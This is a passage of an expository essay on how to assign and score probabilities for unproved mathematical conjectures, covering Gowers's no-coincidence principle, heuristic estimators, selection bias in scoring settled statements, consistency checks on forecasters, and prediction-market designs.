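In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya described how evidence short of proof can support a conjecture. Suppose that conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true. If B was very improbable in itself, A becomes much more credible. If B was quite probable anyway, A becomes only a little more credible. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, derives both patterns from Bayes's rule. Because A implies B, the rule gives

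P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A)].

Suppose A implies B, and A starts with a probability of 50%. If B has a 1% chance of being true if A is false, learning B raises the probability of A to 99%. If that chance is 99%, learning B raises the probability of A to only 50.3%.

Goldbach's conjecture illustrates both patterns. Finding two primes that add up to 10,000,000 hardly supports it, because primes are common enough that some pair would almost certainly do so by chance. But mathematicians have also counted the ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes. If the primes behave like numbers picked at random, apart from simple constraints such as only one of them being even, multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. Under the same assumption, a formula predicts the approximate count for each even number. The counts match these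 predictions closely, which would be very surprising if the primes did not behave this way. If they do, Goldbach's conjecture is almost certainly true.

Gowers also gives a numerical example, in which straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle and no three lines cross at one place. With one to five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A short argument shows that n points never give more than n⁴ regions, so the number cannot keep doubling. The next candidate is the only polynomial of degree four or less that fits all five values, and it predicts 31 regions for six points. Gowers starts with a 75% credence in a polynomial formula and allows a 1 in 6 chance of getting 31 by luck if there is none. Counting 31 regions then raises the credence to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25/6) = 18/19, or about 95%. The polynomial also correctly predicts 57 regions for seven points,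 which raises the credence to about 99.5%.

Gowers calls such reasoning pseudo-Bayesian because mathematicians rarely have exact numbers in mind. The calculation also starts from 75%, a figure that Bayes's rule cannot provide.

### Whether there is likely to be a reason

Gowers proposes that a probability for a mathematical statement is about whether certain arguments exist. Someone who calls a conjecture probably true is judging that there is unlikely to be any reason for it to fail. This judgment bears on the truth of the conjecture because of what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

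For example, mathematicians believe that π is normal, though nobody knows how to prove even that its digits do not all become 0s and 1s after some point. Gowers argues that a bias in the digits would need a reason, and that almost any imaginable reason would produce a bias within the first million digits. Computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without revealing a bias.

A judgement of this kind can be reasonable and still be wrong. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is less than a trillionth away from a whole number. Numbers built from e, π and square roots usually have fractional parts that look random, so a person who knew nothing else about this one would have thought it extremely unlikely to be that close to a whole number. Gowers calls that judgement perfectly reasonable, though mistaken. The number is so close because it equals 640,320³ + 744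 plus a series of very small terms. A person who knew that 163 has a special role in number theory would have had reason to assign a higher probability. Two people can therefore disagree widely about a statement even when both handle their evidence well.

Some claims would be astonishing if true but would not be coincidences in any random model. For example, if P = NP, every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Factorizations are easy to check by multiplying, and that alone would guarantee a fast way to factor huge numbers. Gowers therefore extends the principle to a no-miracle principle, under which any apparent miracle in mathematics has a reason.

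The account also explains why mathematicians are more confident in some conjectures than others. In 2023 Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance but was more confident in Goldbach's conjecture. Andrew Odlyzko, who had computed enormous numbers of zeros of the zeta function, had warned that the function settles into its typical behaviour very slowly. It was therefore hard, but not impossible, to imagine a reason for a counterexample beyond the reach of computers.

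One difficulty is that a reason either exists or does not, so "there is probably no reason" still assigns a probability to something fixed. Gowers interprets it as a claim about frequency, namely that only a few apparent miracles of a certain kind have explanations. The reference-class problem returns, because anyone who learns more about a conjecture may assign it to a different kind.

### Natural and artificial statements

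Gowers offers a variant of Goldbach's conjecture in which no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but every other even number greater than 2 is. Every even number checked so far fits both conjectures, yet nobody believes the variant. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle about induction in general.

Gowers answers that the original could fail only by a miracle, because large even numbers such as 2^1,000,000,000 should be sums of two primes in a vast number of ways. The variant fails if the primes behave as usual.

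This answer requires a way to recognize a miracle. The six digits of π that start at the 20th decimal place are 626433. That string had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there, but it surprises nobody, whereas 000000 would. Gowers counts an improbable event as a miracle only if it has a simple, natural description. He regards a description as more natural the less it depends on arbitrary constants. He does not claim that this fully solves Goodman's puzzle. Experienced mathematicians may agree on what is natural, but anyone who grades their credences by this standard must rely on that same taste.

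### Franklin's puzzle about necessary truths

An older tradition treats probability as a logical relation that measures how strongly evidence e supports a hypothesis h. In *Logical probability and the strength of mathematical conjectures*, the philosopher of mathematics James Franklin applies this view to conjectures and asks how e can give h only partial support when, in mathematics, e typically entails h, even if nobody knows it yet. This is the problem of logical omniscience in another form.

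The statistician Briggs, who quotes the puzzle, replies that nobody derives a theorem from the stated evidence without many unstated premises and intermediate steps. The theorem has probability 1 once those are included, but a person who lacks them has different evidence. This reply makes support depend on the steps a person has actually taken, much as Gaifman's local algebras do, so it also gives up the standard rule that everything entailed by the evidence has probability 1.

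Briggs adds that mathematicians' evidence for the Riemann hypothesis made it highly probable, but that "high" is not a number without a further premise, such as "high means at least 90%". Scoring rules apply only to numerical probabilities, so such a judgement cannot be scored until the person adds such a premise.

### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, has tried to make heuristic reasoning precise enough for a computer. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule mathematicians already use informally. If we know nothing about how two events are related, we estimate the chance of both by multiplying their separate chances. We revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

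Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2. About 1 in ln x of the numbers near x are prime, so if these events were independent, x and x + 2 would both be prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Summing this over every x up to a million predicts about 6,250 pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. It is also more likely to be divisible by 3, 5 and each larger prime, which makes it less likely to be prime. Correcting for both effects raises the estimate by about 32%, to 8,250. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

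The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, because the predicted number of pairs grows without limit. Applied carelessly to primes that differ by 1, it also gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty they call chance, which is how far the true answer may differ from the prediction by luck if the independence assumptions are sound. The probabilities leave out defeasibility, the possibility that someone will overturn those assumptions.

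A less obvious failure involves the equation a³ + b³ = c³. A method that treats sums of two cubes as unrelated to cubes gives a probability of 1 that some positive whole numbers satisfy it. The method predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million, and gives a chance of about 5% that there are none in that range. In fact there are no solutions of any size. One solution would generate infinitely many others by a complicated formula, and every large solution would have to come from smaller ones in this way, so the method is wrong to treat solutions as independent. Someone who reported the method's probability of 1 as their own credence would receive an infinite log penalty.

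The method did better on a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no positive whole numbers satisfy this equation, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very rare solutions. Noam Elkies refuted Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample has d = 422,481.

### How likely is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture?

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18. An even number n just beyond that limit can be written as a sum of two positive whole numbers in about 2 × 10^18 ways. Since ln n is about 42.8, each of the two numbers has roughly a 1 in 42.8 chance of being prime, and the chance that both are prime is about 1 in 1,835. A simple random model therefore predicts about 1.1 × 10^15 ways to write n as a sum of two primes. Allowing for small divisors raises this to at least 1.4 × 10^15.

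In the simple model, the different ways are independent, so the chance that none of them works is about

e^(−1.1 × 10^15).

Larger even numbers can be written as a sum of two primes in more ways. Adding the chances for all of them multiplies this figure by only about 2,000, so the total is still of order e^(−10^15), a decimal that begins with more than 400 trillion zeros.

This is the chance of a counterexample if the model is right, and nobody can be nearly that sure of the model. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the primes depart from the model in a way that matters here, and that half of such departures would produce a counterexample. Their credence in a counterexample should then be one in two million, since the model's own figure is too small to make a noticeable difference. The equation in cubes shows how one overlooked connection can make a calculation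 of this kind fail. A mistake in the reasoning, or in the program that did the checking, is also far more likely than e^(−10^15).

Ignoring these doubts can greatly worsen a person's log score. Someone who gives a counterexample a probability of one in two million has a penalty of 0.0000005 if the conjecture is true and about 14.5 if it is false. Someone who gives it a probability of e^(−10^15) does better by less than a millionth of a point if the conjecture is true, but has a penalty of 10^15 if it is false.

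### The Pólya and Mertens conjectures

Extensive numerical evidence has misled mathematicians before. In 1919 Pólya considered a running total that goes up by 1 for each whole number with an even number of prime factors and down by 1 for each with an odd number, counting repeated factors (so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Pólya's conjecture is that from 2 onwards the total never rises above 0. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it eventually does, and Minoru Tanaka later found that this first happens at 906,150,257.

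The Mertens conjecture, from the late 19th century, concerns a similar total that skips every number divisible by a square greater than 1. It states that the total stays between −√n and √n for every n above 1. Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without identifying a specific counterexample, and a later search up to 10^16 found none.

If the steps up and down were like coin tosses, the totals would eventually cross 0 and exceed √n, so the random model gives each conjecture a probability of 0. But someone who simply counted confirmed cases would have been almost certain of both. Small cases are poor evidence here, because a large excursion may take a very long time to build up. For Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, larger even numbers have more ways to be a sum of two primes, so the most likely counterexamples were the small numbers that mathematicians checked first.

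The coin-tossing model was not entirely right either. It gives a chance of only about 1 in 40,000 that Pólya's total would stay at or below 0 for as long as it did. An explanation from the zeta function is that the total has a downward bias about as large as its usual fluctuations.

In 1942, Albert Ingham gave a better reason for doubt by showing that either conjecture would force infinitely many exact relations between the heights of the zeta function's zeros. Nobody knew any reason for such relations to exist, so by the no-coincidence principle, Ingham's result was strong evidence against both conjectures 16 years before the first was refuted and 43 years before the second. The two cases show that counting examples is a poor basis for confidence, but probabilities that carefully summarized the arguments would have done fairly well.

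### Heuristic estimators

In all of these cases, people had to notice which connections mattered. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that can take over once someone has pointed them out. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of formal arguments about it, and return a best guess based on those arguments. A proof checker also takes a statement and an argument, but it establishes nothing about the statement unless the argument is a complete proof.

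*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no other information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so the estimate for the twenty digits is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

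The first proof moved the estimate further from the truth, raising the squared error from 144 to 156.25, even though the estimator had handled the proof perfectly. The 2022 paper treats this as unavoidable. An observer who scored the estimator after every argument would sometimes penalize it for handling an argument correctly.

That paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. It should estimate a constant correctly, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. Its estimates should never contradict a proof it has received. Irrelevant arguments should not affect its estimates, nor should the order or repetition of arguments. It should treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them. The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

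Some of these requirements are hard to combine with giving sensible probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, shows that an estimator for logical circuits can both add correctly and respect proofs. But no such estimator that runs in polynomial time can also keep its estimates between 0 and 1, unless P = PP, an equality that would make some very hard counting problems easy. An estimate of 1.2 for a probability has no sensible log score. Lowering it to 1 would improve its Brier score whether the statement is true or false, but after such changes the estimates might no longer add correctly. For example, estimates of 0.7, 0.6 and −0.3 for three exclusive possibilities total 1, but they total 1.3 after the last is raised to 0.

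### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper also proposes that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If its estimate before seeing the proof about √101 is 90, then 90 should also be its best guess of what it will estimate afterwards. This requirement, iterated estimation, is named after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. The prices of a logical inductor eventually have a similar property. A companion requirement, error orthogonality, is that the estimator should estimate no correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimate of another.

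A programmer could make an estimator satisfy iterated estimation by having it recognize questions about its own future estimates and return its current estimate, without improving its reasoning about anything else. It is an open question whether also requiring the estimator to respect proofs would rule this out. Iterated estimation is also awkward to use in a search for good estimators, because even its simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

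Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the estimator's own estimate of its errors with a test over many problems. The errors should average zero over a specified distribution and be uncorrelated with chosen, easily computed predictors. This requirement is close to Kosoy's orthogonality condition. Christiano and colleagues ran into problems with it in both of their case studies.

The first concerned the average product of several related quantities that follow bell curves. They proved that computing an accurate estimate with a simple linear form is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The second concerned the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, you multiply the entries in each possible selection of one entry from every row and column, then add up the products. Standard linear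 regression gives an estimator that passes the accuracy test for three predictors, but it sometimes returns a negative number for a table with only positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator avoids this mistake but fails the accuracy test.

They conclude that the approach is unlikely to succeed. The permanent is the more useful case for choosing between standards, because the estimator with the better average statistical performance did not account for an argument that any mathematician would accept.

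### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These circuits map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits, and no two inputs give the same output. A circuit is special here if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

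For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). For general n, this chance is about e^(−2^n). Some circuits give no such outputs from these inputs for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

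The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. The program would accept every special circuit when given the right advice for that circuit, but would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice corresponds to the reason in Gowers's principle, and it need not prove that the circuit is special.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the center thinks it is probably impossible to prove or refute from the standard axioms of mathematics. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The March 2025 post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones, given one additional assumption.

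In a discussion of the conjecture, Hilton suggests replacing mathematical taste with a measure of complexity. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 different possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur, and only an excess over that number needs a reason. The measure gives Gowers's "natural description" a definite meaning where a formal language is available, but people would still have to choose the language.

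The Alignment Research Center hopes to use such explanations to understand neural networks. Its later account of the programme, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a central place to the Matching Sampling Principle, which uses estimates from random sampling as the benchmark.

### Does this standard need a track record?

The 2022 paper states that a heuristic estimator's outputs "need not be calibrated". It proposes testing an estimator on a large collection of informal arguments that experts find convincing, some of them kept secret until the test. The estimator should reach the same conclusions as the experts and keep to them when someone supplies misleading arguments. Because the test compares the estimator with expert judgement instead of the truth, it can include unsettled conjectures, but it would miss any error that all the experts shared.

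The paper also uses calibration to limit how low an estimate for a true statement should go. There are at most 2^k statements of k bits. If a calibrated estimator gives some of them probabilities below 2^(−k), we should expect at most one of those to be true. So once a good estimator has seen all the relevant arguments, it should seldom give a true k-bit statement a probability much below 2^(−k), which limits its log penalty to about 0.69k. This limit is loose, since it allows a penalty of 69 for a 100-bit statement, but applying it doesn't require choosing a reference class.

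The authors also defend heuristic arguments as a whole by appealing to experience. They say that a logical inductor would not change its price for the twin prime conjecture on first seeing the argument from independence, but would come to trust such arguments after they had made good predictions. They see themselves as in the same position. From a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because they had no formal rules to guard against their own bias. The figure is also not a track record, because it estimates how often such arguments exist rather than how often their conclusions are true.

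Gowers too rests the no-coincidence principle on experience, and admits to finding it mysterious that mathematics should obey it.

A single credence can therefore be well founded without a track record, as the reasonable mistake about e^(π√163) shows, but the rules that produced it need one. Two estimators might treat every argument consistently and still give different weight to a numerical pattern, and only settled statements can show which weight is better. The choice of arguments also matters, since Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for true but misleading arguments will usually find some. A fair comparison would give every reasoner all the arguments known on a certain date, such as those about the Pólya and Mertens conjectures in 1942, and score their credences on the statements that mathematicians settled afterwards.

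## How to score statements that nobody has settled

Nobody can score a credence without knowing whether the statement is true, and most interesting conjectures are open. Some of the four standards still apply to them. A researcher can check whether the credences are coherent and how well they reflect the heuristic evidence, but cannot calculate an average score.

The simplest plan is to wait and score each credence once someone settles the statement, but settled statements are not a random sample.

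### The bias in waiting

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 100 conjectures and 80 of them are true, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Over the next ten years, mathematicians find counterexamples to 10 of the 20 false conjectures but prove only 8 of the 80 true ones.

| | All 100 conjectures | The 18 settled ones |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 8 |
| False | 20 | 10 |
| Fraction true | 80% | 44% |
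| Brier score of the forecaster | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Brier score of always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster now looks badly overconfident, and does worse than someone who says 50% about everything.

If we knew that mathematicians had settled a tenth of the true conjectures and half of the false ones, we could correct for this by counting each proved conjecture ten times and each refuted one twice, which would bring the Brier score back to 0.16. But to know those rates, we would have to know how many of the 82 open conjectures are true. From the record alone, anywhere from 8 to 90 of the 100 conjectures could be true, and the Brier score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.59.

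The bias can also run the other way, for example if the false conjectures fail only at numbers too large for a computer to reach. Its direction depends on who settles the statements and with what tools. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to an AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. The share of false conjectures may differ from 21%, because a general argument can also refute a statement and the problems the model left unsolved may be quite different. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved. Many of the others are solved only in special cases, so a scorer would have to leave the original statements unscored.

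Choosing the problems in advance doesn't remove the bias if the choice depends on how easy an answer would be to check. The research group Epoch AI notes that two earlier benchmarks of open problems included only problems whose solutions are much easier to verify than to find. Such a benchmark would probably exclude a conjecture whose only proof is long and difficult.

Some databases record information that would help. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems in a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, 576 of them resolved and 645 not. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, lists the labels the database uses for problems that are not simply solved, including "falsifiable" and "verifiable". A finite calculation could refute a falsifiable conjecture if it is false but could not prove it if it is true, and the reverse holds for a verifiable one. Computer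 searches therefore bias the settled sample toward false statements in the first group and true statements in the second. A scorer who reported the groups separately would at least show where to expect the bias.

### Undecidable statements and called-off bets

The same database has labels for problems that are "independent", "not provable" or "not disprovable". The axioms neither prove nor refute an independent statement, so waiting for a proof or refutation is useless.

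Proving that a statement is independent of the axioms sometimes settles whether it is true. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation from the axioms of arithmetic would refute the conjecture. A proof that no such refutation exists would therefore show that the conjecture is true, and a scorer could reasonably grade it as true. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is harder to score. It is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, no calculation could settle it, and mathematicians disagree about whether it has a truth value.

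MacFie points out that a bet on a statement has no defined outcome if neither a proof nor a refutation exists. MacFie therefore considers only decidable problems, which some program always answers correctly, such as whether a number is prime.

Another solution is to call the bet off and return the stakes if nobody settles the statement. This changes what the price means. Let q be a person's credence in the statement, s the chance that someone settles it if it is true, and t the chance that someone settles it if it is false. The fair price of the called-off bet is

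x = qs / [qs + (1 − q)t].

For the conjectures above, q is 80%, s is 10% and t is 50%, which gives 0.08/0.18, or 44%. A forecaster who knows that only settled statements will be scored gets the best expected score by stating 44%. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, but for the probability that the statement is true given that somebody settles it. That probability equals the forecaster's credence in the statement only if true and false statements are equally likely to be settled, or if the forecaster is already certain.

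If a bet on a statement is called off unless the axioms settle it, the fair price can be far from the probability that the statement is true. For example, Gödel proved that the axioms of arithmetic, if they are consistent, cannot prove their own consistency. Someone who bets on their consistency under these terms loses if anyone derives a contradiction but can never win, so the fair price is zero, even though hardly any mathematician doubts that arithmetic is consistent.

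A scorer can avoid called-off bets by setting a date and asking for three probabilities: that someone will have proved the statement by then, that someone will have refuted it, and that neither will have happened. For the conjectures above, the correct probabilities over ten years are 8%, 10% and 82%. One of the three outcomes is certain to hold on the chosen date, so ordinary scoring works. But the 8% depends on both how likely the conjecture is to be true and how hard it is to prove, so the scorer again needs the settlement rates to recover the 80%.

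### Consistency checks and the Riemann chain

A researcher can test whether a person's credences are coherent in de Finetti's sense before anyone settles the statements. The two simplest checks are that the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that no statement gets a higher credence than one it implies.

The Riemann hypothesis is part of a long chain of implications. It is the claim that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends this claim to a larger family of functions, which encode how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on, and therefore implies the original. The original in turn implies that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Cook (2026), in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that if no zero has a real part above θ, the usual estimate of the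 number of primes below x is wrong by at most a constant times x^θ ln x. A smaller θ therefore gives a stronger claim.

The weakest of these three statements fell first. OpenAI's October release included a proof for 7/8, and in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from a result of this kind. Alpöge's proof in November covered both the original hypothesis and the generalized one, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist had stated these credences in September 2026:

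| Statement | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | 75% | 5% |
| Riemann hypothesis | 90% | 10% |
| No zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8 | 80% | 15% |

The optimist has made a mistake, because the Riemann hypothesis implies the claim about 7/8 and so cannot be more likely than it. Anyone who knew of the implication could have pointed this out in September. The pessimist's credences satisfy this constraint.

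The chain also determines how a consistent reasoner should respond to partial progress. Someone who gave 90% to the Riemann hypothesis and 95% to the claim about 7/8 should have raised the first to 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%, after learning of the October proof. But a scorer should be careful about counting such statements separately, since one proof of the generalized hypothesis would settle all three.

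The extended Riemann hypothesis, which applies the Riemann hypothesis to every number field (a number system obtained by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions), is still open. Thorner's *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026) first excluded zeros with real parts above 1 − 1/6000 for all these fields. Cook's *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lowered this limit to 1 − 1/32 and then to slightly less than 7/8. Nobody has proved a limit of 3/4, so a forecaster can still make the optimist's mistake by giving that claim a lower probability than the extended hypothesis, which implies it.

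### Measuring inconsistency by arbitrage

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned consistency checks into a score. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), they treat a forecaster's probabilities as the prices of a logarithmic market maker, a program designed by the economist Robin Hanson that will always trade. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to r receives ln(r/p) if the statement is true and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is false. In each case, the payment equals the change in the log score. The inconsistency score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee through arbitrage.

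Suppose the forecaster gives p to a statement and q to its negation. The trader moves the prices to r and 1 − r, and chooses r so that the profit is the same whether the statement is true or false. A little algebra gives a profit of

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

For credences of 0.6 and 0.6 this is 0.04, which is exactly how much worse that pair's total log score is than that of 0.5 and 0.5. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is 0.057. The last two pairs both have sums 0.1 away from 1, but their values differ because the logarithm penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

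The optimist's two inconsistent credences can be scored in the same way. A trader would move both to about 86% and be sure of a profit of at least 0.02, so the optimist fails the check.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used simpler measures than arbitrage. They wrote 380 questions about future events, in 1,220 variants, and put them to two of OpenAI's language models of the time. The checks covered negations, paraphrases, Bayes's rule, and quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the world record for the 100 metres. They scaled each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. In another test, they told the models to write down the opposite question and answer both together.

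| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One-way change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes's rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The percentages are the shares of strong violations. The extra instruction nearly eliminated these violations for negations but did not help with the other checks. Both models are now several generations old, so the rates are of historical interest, but the fact that fixing one check did not fix the others is relevant to anyone who trains a model to be consistent.

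Their experiment with chess is closer to mathematics, because the result of a position under perfect play is already determined. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board cannot change the result. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 200,000 such positions, its evaluations of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5, a glaring error, in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as far reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, as one would hope for a reasoner under deductive uncertainty.

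Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, which these experiments did not show. They used ten consistency checks and two sets of questions with known answers: 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 generated from news articles. For each check they built 500 groups of related questions. They ran eight language models with various prompts, left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, and compared inconsistency with accuracy. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

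| Check, measured by arbitrage | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A implies B, so P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency was a fair guide to accuracy overall. It did somewhat better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge test (correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores). But negation and implication, the two checks that are easiest to apply to conjectures, were much less informative than the check on conditional probabilities. The sample of models was small, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to do better on every measure.

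A further experiment suggests that consistency does not itself cause accuracy. Paleka and colleagues replaced one small model's forecasts with the consistent probabilities that a trader would have moved them to. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy. Training a model to pass consistency checks might therefore destroy the correlation between consistency and accuracy that made the checks useful.

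A reasoner can also be consistent and wrong. The pessimist in the Riemann example offered no arbitrage on the three statements, but all three were true, so the pessimist's average Brier score was 0.81. The inconsistent optimist averaged 0.04. Passing a consistency check therefore doesn't show that any credence is right, although failing one proves that at least one is wrong.

### Why large markets are hard to keep consistent

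In principle, a market could enforce all of these checks. The market maker would give a weight to every combination of truth values, and the price of each bet would be the fraction of the total weight on combinations where the bet pays out. These prices are coherent, so they allow no arbitrage. But 100 statements have about 10^30 combinations, which is too many to list.

In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) asked whether Hanson's market maker could find the right prices without going through every combination of truth values. When all combinations have equal weight, the price of a formula is the fraction of them that satisfy it, so pricing the formula means counting those combinations. For example, the price of "A or B" is 3/4 because three of the four combinations make it true. Chen and colleagues proved that pricing is #P-hard even under severe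 restrictions on what traders may bet on. In some of these cases, an exchange that only matches buyers with sellers can run in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from having to quote consistent prices at all times.

Market designers therefore use approximations or limit the bets they allow. Chen and colleagues give an approximation for bets on the order of a list, such as the finishing order in a race. *Designing a Combinatorial Financial Options Market* (2021) uses constraint generation to keep related prices consistent, adding logical constraints as needed instead of all at the start. It also cites evidence of arbitrage opportunities that persist between logically related contracts on different exchanges, so traders do not always remove inconsistencies on their own. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (2024) uses computational geometry to analyse which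 kinds of combinations a market maker can price efficiently.

The designer of a market on an election or a race knows which combinations of results are possible, but whether one conjecture can be true while another is false may itself be an open problem. A market maker can enforce only the known implications between conjectures, so the first trader to prove a new one could profit from it. That need not be a defect, because the profit would reward useful mathematics even if both conjectures stayed open.

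### Paying forecasters by each other's reports

Peer prediction scores each report against another participant's report instead of the truth value. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), participants report probabilities one after another, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each report. The final report is then used in place of the truth value, and all but a few participants are paid according to how close their reports were to it. The reasoning is that a later participant knows more, having seen the earlier reports, so their report is a reasonable substitute for an answer that nobody can check.

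If the final report is r and an earlier participant said x, the earlier participant's penalty is the cross-entropy

−r ln x − (1 − r) ln(1 − x).

This is the log score with r in place of the truth value. Its expected value is lowest when x equals the participant's expected value of r. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 70% in a conjecture and thinks the final report r will be 90% with probability 3/4 and 10% with probability 1/4. The average is 70%, so the mathematician gets the lowest expected score by reporting their true credence.

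The argument requires the mathematician to expect that later participants will report honestly, take the earlier evidence into account and interpret it in roughly the same way. Those are strong assumptions for a disputed conjecture. A mathematician with a credence of 60% who expects the final report to be 90%, because everyone else overrates the numerical evidence, does best by saying 90%. If all the participants expect one another to say 99%, each does best by saying 99%, whatever they believe. Their penalty is then only 0.06, compared with 0.69 if they all say 50%.

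A market of this kind could therefore have paid people for believing the Mertens conjecture while the numerical evidence looked good. Someone who found a strong argument against the conjecture would have profited only by persuading later participants. A market that waited until the conjecture was settled would eventually have paid that person even if nobody else had been persuaded.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers the name "self-resolving market" misleading, because the participants deal only with a market maker and the design is closer to sequential peer prediction. It is more critical of ordinary markets that pay out on their own final price, which it compares to a bubble, since nothing outside the market determines what a share is worth. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate ended up paying traders according to its final prices,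 because the replications took much longer than planned. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. However, the traders had believed that the actual replications would determine their payments, so their success is no evidence that a market would work if everyone knew from the start that payments would never depend on the truth.

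## How mathematicians' beliefs about conjectures have fared

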